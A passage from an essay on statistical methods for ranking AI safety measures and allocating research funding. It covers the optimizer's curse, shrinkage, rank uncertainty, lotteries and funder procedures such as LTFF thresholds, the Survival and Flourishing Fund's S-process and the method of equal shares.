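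The effect shrinks slowly as the best option's lead grows. When three options are one standard error apart, the winner's average is expected to be 0.54 standard errors too high. Smith and Winkler first reported 0.22, but a mistake in their simulation had made their figures too low, and they corrected them in 2007. In the earlier example with rivals 0.3 and 0.6 points behind, the winner's average among five evaluators is about 0.3 points too high, which is as large as the true gap between first and second place.

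A regulator should therefore expect the chosen measure to turn out slightly worse than its average rating, even if the panel was unbiased. This matters most when the regulator compares the measure with a fixed standard, such as the cost of acting, or with an option whose value is better known.

When some items have fewer ratings than others, the curse also affects the order. Averages of fewer ratings vary more, so they are more likely to end up at the top or bottom of the ranking. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, eight of the 76 ranked areas had only three ratings for importance. Three of these areas are in the top 12 and the other five are in the bottom nine. Some may belong there, since four of the low ones are theoretical topics in deep learning that experts may rightly consider remote from severe harm. But noise alone would also tend to produce this pattern.

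### Pulling averages towards the middle

*Shrinkage* corrects for this by moving each average towards the overall mean, and by moving it further when it rests on fewer ratings:

shrunken average = w × own average + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = n ÷ (n + variance within areas ÷ variance between areas)

The variance within areas is the noise in a single rating, and the variance between areas measures how much their true values differ. The weight w is the reliability of the average.

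Suppose the true values average 3.8 for importance and 3.4 for tractability, with a variance of 0.36 between areas, and ratings of the same area have a variance of 1. An average of three ratings then gets a weight of 0.52, and an average of nine gets 0.76. The leading area has three ratings, so its importance falls from 5.00 to 4.42. Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents has nine, so its importance falls only from 4.67 to 4.46. Multiplying the shrunken averages for importance and tractability moves oversight from fourth place to first, with a score of 18.0, and the former leader drops to third, with 17.3.

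These assumptions are guesses, but we can check them against the full table of results. Across the 76 areas, average importance has a mean of 3.82 and a variance of 0.44, and average tractability has a mean of 3.53 and a variance of 0.24. If the variance within areas is 1, noise accounts for about 0.19 of each variance, which leaves about 0.25 for real differences in importance and only 0.05 for those in tractability. The assumed 0.36 was therefore too high, especially for tractability.

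The noise itself is harder to estimate. O'Brien and colleagues published variances only for five areas with strong agreement and ten with strong disagreement, and these range from 0.20 to 2.97. The table below tries three values:

| Assumptions | Oversight of LLM-agents | Latent capabilities | Emergence and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 19.7 (4th) | 18.6 (6th) | 21.3 (1st) |
| First illustration | 18.0 (1st) | 17.7 (2nd) | 17.3 (3rd) |
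| Re-estimated, variance within areas 0.5 | 18.3 (1st) | 17.9 (3rd) | 18.1 (2nd) |
| Re-estimated, variance within areas 1 | 16.5 (1st) | 16.4 (2nd) | 15.8 (3rd) |
| Re-estimated, variance within areas 1.3 | 15.2 (1st) | 14.9 (2nd) | 14.8 (joint 7th) |

Oversight comes first in all four rows with shrinkage, but its lead is small. In the last row, noise explains all the variation in tractability, so the ratings are no evidence that money would achieve more in one area than in another. Under the first illustration's assumptions, the variance between areas would have to be about 0.8 for the former leader to stay first. That is nearly twice the variance of the importance averages, noise included.

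Oversight's first place also depends on treating every area as equally noisy. The experts agreed unusually closely about latent capabilities, with variances of 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability. Latent capabilities leads by 17.8 to 17.5 if the common value of 1 in the fourth row is replaced with the published variances for it and oversight. But a variance calculated from a few ratings is unreliable. For example, the former leader's three importance ratings were all perfect scores, so their variance is zero, though they are surely not free of noise.

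The basic idea of *hierarchical Bayesian analysis* is to estimate the overall mean and the spread from the items themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did a paper on decision trees a year later. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in evaluations at Meta. It also worked when the data substantially violated its assumptions.

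If every evaluator rates every measure, as in the invented table from the first section, shrinkage pulls all the averages toward the overall mean by the same proportion, so it can't change their order. But it does reduce the gaps between them. The average of five ratings in that table has an estimated reliability of 0.38, so the 0.2-point gap between audits and incident reporting shrinks to 0.08, which leaves a probability of only about 55% that audits are the better measure.

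### Specialised subjects with few evaluators

Shrinkage seems unfair to specialised areas. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate only the areas they knew, so an area may have three ratings because only three respondents understood it. If that area is excellent, shrinkage lowers its score because few respondents knew it.

But shrinkage helps specialised areas as often as it hurts them. The lowest-ranked area, on the mathematics of how models learn, also had three ratings on each question. Under the assumptions of the first illustration, shrinkage raises its score from 4.7 to 8.1. Without shrinkage, a funder looking only at the top of the list would mostly see the specialised areas whose few evaluators happened to be generous.

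A better version of the objection is that specialists may make smaller errors than other evaluators, so three of them would deserve more weight than the formula gives them. An analyst could use a lower noise variance for specialists, but would need evidence that their errors are smaller. In the grant-review study by Hesselberg and colleagues, reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed more than ordinary panel members did.

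The overall mean may also be the wrong target. The three areas on testing for specific dangers (weapons, deception and cyberattacks) all had average importance ratings of 4.5 or more. If such tests are generally important, the analyst should pull each area's rating towards the average for this category instead, which would lower it much less. However, the category average is based on only 11 ratings, and most of them probably came from the same few people, since experts chose whole categories to rate. The analyst should therefore pull the category average part of the way towards the overall mean too. The analyst should also define the categories before seeing the results, because otherwise someone could keep a favourite area's rating high by grouping it with other highly rated areas.

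*Expert Survey*, a web summary of the results by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), advises funders to support evaluations of dangerous capabilities, among other things. This is safer than funding only the top-ranked area, since several evaluation areas scored well. Still, a funder interested in a specialised area would learn more from asking five more specialists about it than from any statistical adjustment.

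### How uncertain the ranks are

The *bootstrap* is a common way to show how uncertain a ranking is. The analyst draws a new panel at random from the actual evaluators, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The analyst then recalculates the averages and notes the order. Repeating this many times shows how often each measure takes each rank. With the ratings in the first section's table, audits come first in 57% of all possible draws, incident reporting in 40%, output filtering in 3% and whistleblower protection in none.

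These percentages are not the chances that each measure is best. Whistleblower protection never comes first in the draws because all five evaluators rated audits above it, but a sixth evaluator might not. The bootstrap also treats the observed gaps as the true ones. If two measures are equally good, one will still have the higher average by chance, and the bootstrap will centre its draws on that gap. In about one such case in ten, it will put one measure ahead in at least 95% of the draws.

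*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) recommends drawing bootstrap samples smaller than the original sample, which makes the results vary more. In a ranking of schools, the ordinary bootstrap gave 95% intervals more than 14 places wide on average. Using samples about a third of the original size made them 58% wider, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) describes another correction, which smooths the ranks so that a tiny difference no longer counts as a whole place, then widens the interval to allow for near ties. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using the bootstrap for ranks, because institutions often differ so little that the intervals are too short.

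The HSD in that title is a method from the statistician John Tukey. It compares every pair of averages and sets a margin wide enough to allow for all the comparisons at once. A measure's best possible rank is one plus the number of measures that beat it by more than the margin, and its worst possible rank is the total number of measures minus the number it beats by more than the margin. In the first section's table, the margin at the 95% level is about 2.9 points, while the largest gap between two averages is 1.8. Each of the four measures could therefore hold any rank from first to fourth. This answer is cautious, but it is closer to what twenty ratings can support than the bootstrap result that whistleblower protection never comes first.

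Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, combined shrinkage with ranks. They estimated the true value of each grant proposal, with its uncertainty, and calculated its *expected rank*:

expected rank = 1 + sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better

Using the estimated variances, the expected ranks for the measures in the first section's table are 1.8 for audits, 1.9 for incident reporting, 3.0 for filtering and 3.3 for whistleblower protection. Audits and incident reporting are nearly tied at the top, and the other two are more than one rank behind, which can't be seen from a plain ranking from 1 to 4.

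Heyard and colleagues also tested the method on simulated panels of ten assessors and 50 proposals. The typical error in a proposal's rank was 2.1 places when they used plain averages and 1.9 when they used expected ranks. This improvement is small, so the main benefit of the method is showing which differences to ignore.

### When more ratings are worth their cost

Heyard and colleagues cite research showing that reliably detecting small differences between average scores would take 100 or more reviewers per proposal. But a regulator doesn't always need to detect them, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal measures does little harm. The average loss is the true gap multiplied by the chance of a wrong choice. With five evaluators and a noise of 1 point, the losses for two measures are:

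| True gap | Chance of choosing the worse measure | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 6% | 0.06 |

The loss is largest when the gap is about half a point, and it never exceeds 0.11 points. Using twenty evaluators would halve that maximum to about 0.05.

The regulator can make a similar calculation from ratings it already has. For audits and incident reporting, using the same variances as before, five more evaluators would raise the expected value of the chosen measure by about 0.09 points on the scale from 0 to 10. Ten more would raise it by 0.12 and twenty more by 0.15. Knowing the measures' true values would raise it by only 0.21. Whether the extra evaluators are worth hiring depends on how much harm a tenth of a point represents. For a rule that affects a whole industry, a gain of that size could easily justify a few days of experts' time.

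More ratings are most valuable for measures that could plausibly be the best and whose values are still uncertain. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, a funder would learn much more from five more ratings of the importance of emergence and scaling than from five more for latent capabilities, which already has 16. The researchers similarly contacted 45 more experts for categories with too few responses. But if the evaluators share a bias, extra ratings will only make the wrong answer look more certain, and the regulator should spend the money on a trial instead.

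### Declaring a tie or drawing lots

If the ratings don't show which of the leading measures is best, the regulator can report a tie. It needs to define a tie beforehand, for example as a probability below 80% that one measure is better than the other. Audits and incident reporting are tied under this definition because that probability is 55%.

Two measures can each be tied with a third without being tied with each other. Incident reporting is tied with audits, and also with filtering, since the probability that it is better than filtering is 77%. But audits are clearly ahead of filtering, with an 81% probability of being better. A workable rule is to count only the leader and the measures tied with it as joint winners, which here are audits and incident reporting.

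Some research funders settle such ties by lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) dates the practice to 2013 at the Health Research Council of New Zealand and 2019 at the Swiss National Science Foundation. Heyard and colleagues suggested a lottery only for proposals whose range of plausible ranks crosses the funding line. They tried this on five panels that awarded fellowships to young researchers. Three panels needed no lottery, and in each of the other two, four proposals would have competed for two places.

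The size of the lottery depends on how much uncertainty the funder chooses to recognise. Heyard and colleagues used intervals with a 50% probability of containing the true rank, which they call a political choice to keep the lotteries small. With 95% intervals, many more proposals would have entered the lottery.

Drawing lots saves the time that panels spend arguing over nearly equal proposals, and it keeps prejudice and lobbying out of the final choice. It also loses little when the proposals really are nearly equal. For example, tossing a coin between audits and incident reporting would lose an average of 0.04 points compared with choosing audits. Surveys have found that most scientists with doctorates support some random selection in grant funding.

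The case for a lottery is weaker for safety measures than for grants. Grant applicants have a claim to equal treatment, which a lottery respects, but audits and incident reporting have no such claim. The public and the companies that must obey a new rule may also object more than scientists do to a decision made by chance. A regulator usually knows things the effectiveness ratings leave out, such as what each measure costs, how soon it could start and how easily a later government could reverse it. If two measures are tied on effectiveness, these differences are good reasons to prefer one. A lottery makes sense only if the measures are still tied after those are considered, or if the officials who would weigh them have a stake in the result.

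## Choosing several measures or dividing a budget

When a regulator can impose two requirements, the two measures with the highest average ratings can be a poor pair, because each measure is rated on its own. Suppose measures A and B would each stop 80% of incidents and measure C would stop 50%. If A and B stop the same incidents, requiring both leaves 20% of all incidents. If C works independently of A, it stops half of the incidents that A misses, so requiring A and C leaves 10%.

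Rating each measure separately can't establish which pair is better. Depending on how much the measures overlap, anywhere from 0% to 20% of incidents could remain with A and B together, and the same is true of A and C. More evaluators would make the three ratings more precise but wouldn't narrow either range.

### Asking evaluators about overlap

The most direct question to ask evaluators is how much a measure would add to one already in force. Evaluators who understood the example would answer that B adds nothing to A and that C halves the remaining incidents.

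The regulator could instead divide incidents into types and ask what share of each type a measure would stop. Suppose 80% of incidents come from faults that tests can reveal and 20% from outside attacks. A and B each stop all the faults and none of the attacks, while C stops half of each. The overlap between A and B is now obvious. But two measures that each stop half the attacks might stop the same half, so the types have to be fairly narrow.

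Asking evaluators about every combination of measures quickly becomes impossible. The 27 measures in the survey by Uuk and colleagues can form 2,925 sets of three and more than 8 million sets of ten. The experts' lists of their ten best measures don't show how much any two measures overlap.

Evaluators can instead choose one measure at a time, which requires fewer estimates. They first pick the best single measure, then the best addition to it, and so on. Choosing three of 27 measures this way takes 27 + 26 + 25 = 78 estimates from each evaluator. If a measure never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, a theorem from 1978 guarantees that the chosen set achieves at least 63% of what the best set of the same size would.

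This guarantee fails for measures that depend on each other. For example, a reporting duty may achieve little unless someone investigates the reports. If reporting and investigation each stop 10% of incidents alone but 95% together, they are the best pair, yet the step-by-step method would choose A and then C. The regulator should therefore also ask which measures depend on others and rate those as a package.

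### Funding everything above a threshold

Funders of AI safety work face a similar problem when they divide a budget among many proposals, and some approve proposals that score above a threshold. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to reduce large-scale risks, one fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may then add scores. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a grant is approved if its average score exceeds a threshold, which was 2.9 at the time of writing and had earlier ranged from 2.0 to 2.5. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund describes almost the same procedure in *Our grantmaking process*, with a threshold likely to be between 2.5 and 3.

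The invented scores below show how a threshold of 2.9 treats different kinds of support:

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate support from everyone | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | Funded |
| One enthusiast | 5, 2, 2, 2 | 2.75 | Rejected |
| One strong opponent | 5, 5, 5, −5 | 2.5 | Rejected |

A single opponent can block a proposal that everyone else gives the highest score. A fund can raise the threshold when money is short, but the score does not determine how large a grant should be. Two proposals for the same work can both pass, because managers score each one separately. Different managers may score different applications, so a proposal can pass because its managers happened to be lenient.

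In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund combined independent voting with discussion aimed at consensus, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). The description of the 2.9 threshold dates from 2023. A later post by the fund gives examples of grants at or just below a threshold, which suggests that the fund kept the basic method, though the number may have changed.

### The S-process, step by step

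The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises recommendations for large donors, mainly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Most of the money goes to AI work, which received 86% of the 2025 total according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) calls its method the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". Evaluators, called recommenders, state how valuable each further dollar would be to a project. This value must stay level or fall as the project receives more money.

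Suppose recommenders R and S each have $300,000 to allocate. In this invented example, the three numbers are the values they place on a project's first, second and third $100,000:

| | Auditor training | Filtering research | Whistleblower hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender R | 12, 7, 3 | 6, 4, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Recommender S | 8, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 9, 7, 4 |

The algorithm takes turns. On each turn, it gives some of one recommender's money to the project where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do most good, counting what the project has already received from anyone. With steps of $100,000, the turns are:

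| Turn | R's money goes to | S's money goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditor training (12) | Hotline (9) |
| 2 | Auditor training (7) | Hotline (7) |
| 3 | Filtering research (6) | Hotline (4) |

The hotline gets $300,000, auditor training $200,000 and filtering research $100,000. If S had acted alone, S would have put $100,000 into auditor training, but R has already paid for the part that S values highly.

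The recommenders then discuss their evaluations, revise their numbers and run the simulation again. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can support as many topics as they like. The numbers become final at the end of the last meeting.

The funder uses a similar method to decide how much money each recommender controls, stating how valuable it would be to defer to each one for a further dollar. If the funder values successive steps of $100,000 at 8, 6, 4 and 2 for R and at 7, 5, 3 and 1 for S, each recommender controls $300,000 of a $600,000 budget. The funder can still adjust the final grants.

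Averaging the two recommenders' numbers first would give each project $200,000. The S-process gives the hotline more because S is very keen on it, although R considers it nearly worthless.

The method rewards evaluators for dishonestly understating a measure's value. If R claimed that every $100,000 for auditor training was worth only 3, S would pay for the first $100,000. R's money would then cover the second, along with $200,000 for filtering research. By R's true values, the result would be worth 30 instead of 26. Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund with getting recommenders to cooperate rather than game the system, and with excluding those who try to game it.

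Overlap between projects also remains a problem, because each curve describes only one project. If two projects would do the same job, a recommender has to notice and lower one of the curves by hand.

### Changes to the S-process in 2025 and 2026

Mowshowitz, who has served as a recommender several times, reports that the core process has stayed the same since 2021. But in 2024 the fund introduced separate Freedom and Fairness Tracks with three recommenders each, alongside a Main Track with six, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). That round also included a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated participant that allocates money using the average of everyone's curves. It controlled about 9% of the recommended money in 2024 and 10% in 2025, so averaging has only a small effect on the allocation.

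The main addition in 2025 was the matching pledge, a promise to match donations that a project raises elsewhere. The algorithm gave a boost to projects that opted for one, for the outside money they would have to attract. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommendations. The Freedom and Fairness Tracks each had three recommenders and an estimated $2–4 million, but Freedom recommenders accounted for $13.99 million and Fairness recommenders for $1.8 million, so equal numbers of recommenders don't guarantee equal influence.

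For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders. A new platform, *Lightcone Commons*, also lets funders defer to evaluators of their choice. It plans to grant about $20 million in its first round. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they recommend, which gives them a reason to recommend more spending.

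A recommender in the 2026 main round criticised the process in *SFF is very suboptimal*. One colleague's curves had implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed them after the critic disagreed. Another participant, possibly that colleague, replied that the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the criticism overall. The critic also suspects that several recommenders left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults.

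The round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. A reply from the fund's side said that recommenders had to skim them all but form opinions on only 50. Even so, drawing 50 curves is much harder than giving 50 scores, and an algorithm will treat a careless curve as a real preference. A regulator who copies the S-process should show evaluators the allocation their curves imply and ask whether they agree with it.

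### Broad support or one convinced evaluator

Threshold scoring usually requires broad support, while the S-process favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund". In 2025, for example, $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came from the Freedom Track. Recommenders can publicly disown a recommendation, but that doesn't block it. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, was recommended for $667,000 although at least two recommenders had disowned the recommendation.

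Other schemes rely on one person even more directly. A single "speculator" can approve an early grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues for giving individuals their own budgets, because many people have specialised knowledge or contacts that let them spot a few good opportunities. A funder can then increase the budgets of those who choose well.

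The case for such single-champion rules is strongest when a few successes account for most of the benefit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) describes its approach as "hits-based giving", accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Suppose one of three evaluators thinks a project has a 10% chance of preventing 1,000 units of harm, and the others think it will achieve nothing. All three expect a second project to prevent 6 units. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first project might score 10, 0 and 0 and lose to the second, which scores 6 from each evaluator.

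But the scale causes that result, not the averaging. The evaluators' expected benefits for the first project are 100, 0 and 0, and their mean of 33 easily beats the second project's. If outcomes are very uneven, the regulator can ask for expected benefits on a scale without an upper limit and still take the mean. A convinced evaluator's influence is then proportional to the benefit they claim, so someone has to check that claim carefully.

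The drawback of a single-champion rule is that one evaluator's mistake is enough to fund a worthless project. If each of ten evaluators independently has a 5% chance of becoming enthusiastic about such a project, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them does. Adding evaluators increases that chance, whereas under averaging it reduces the influence of a mistaken enthusiast. Capping each champion's budget limits how much money a mistake can waste.

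A failed research grant mostly wastes money, but a bad safety requirement can burden a whole industry or make systems less safe. Single-champion rules therefore suit small trials and research better than compulsory measures. For example, a regulator could let one convinced evaluator trigger a trial of a new kind of audit, but require broad support before making the audit compulsory.

Studies of peer review offer some indirect evidence for having a panel remove weak proposals and then letting individuals choose among the rest. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers recognised weak papers better than strong ones. The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed on only three papers for special presentations, so requiring every reviewer to consider a proposal outstanding would exclude most of the proposals that some reviewers admire. Neither result shows that individuals choose better than an average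 of the ratings would.

The S-process can't yet settle this either, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund generally doesn't track what projects do after receiving grants. But its published tables show the amount recommended for every project by each track and under the synthetic mean. Outsiders could use these amounts to compare the later results of projects favoured by one track with those of projects favoured under the synthetic mean.

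### The method of equal shares

A funder may also want every group of evaluators to influence a fair share of the budget. Cities have this aim in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. The *method of equal shares*, which Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2020, divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

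Suppose five evaluators share a $500,000 budget equally, so each controls $100,000. Evaluators 1 to 3 approve of the first three projects below, and evaluators 4 and 5 approve only of the hotline. The figures are invented.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Cost per supporter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor training | $120,000 | 3 | $40,000 | Funded |
| Incident database | $150,000 | 3 | $50,000 | Funded |
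| Filtering research | $180,000 | 3 | $60,000 | Not funded |
| Whistleblower hotline | $180,000 | 2 | $90,000 | Funded |

The method repeatedly funds the affordable project that costs each supporter least. A supporter who can't cover an equal part of the cost pays everything they have left, and the other supporters cover the difference. After the first two projects, evaluators 1 to 3 have only $10,000 each, so they can't afford filtering research. Evaluators 4 and 5 still have their full shares and can pay for the hotline.

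Funding the projects with the most approvals would have chosen the first three, leaving $50,000 unspent and funding nothing that evaluators 4 and 5 support. Equal shares also leaves $50,000 unspent in this example. Organisers often deal with leftover money by increasing everyone's imaginary share and repeating the calculation, as long as the chosen projects still fit within the real budget.

This result is fair if the evaluators disagree about values, for example about which harms deserve attention. If they are estimating a fact, the number of people who hold a view matters only as evidence that it is correct. Suppose exactly one of two projects works, three evaluators back the first and two back the second. If each evaluator is independently right 60% of the time and both projects were equally plausible beforehand, the majority has a 60% chance of being right. Giving all the money to its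 project puts an expected 60% of the budget into the one that works. Dividing the money 60–40 lowers that to:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

Dividing the budget can still make sense when each extra dollar does less good than the last. If half of the budget would achieve 70% of what the full budget could, an equal division achieves 70% whichever project works, while funding only the majority's choice achieves an expected 60%. Even then, the best division need not match the number of evaluators on each side.
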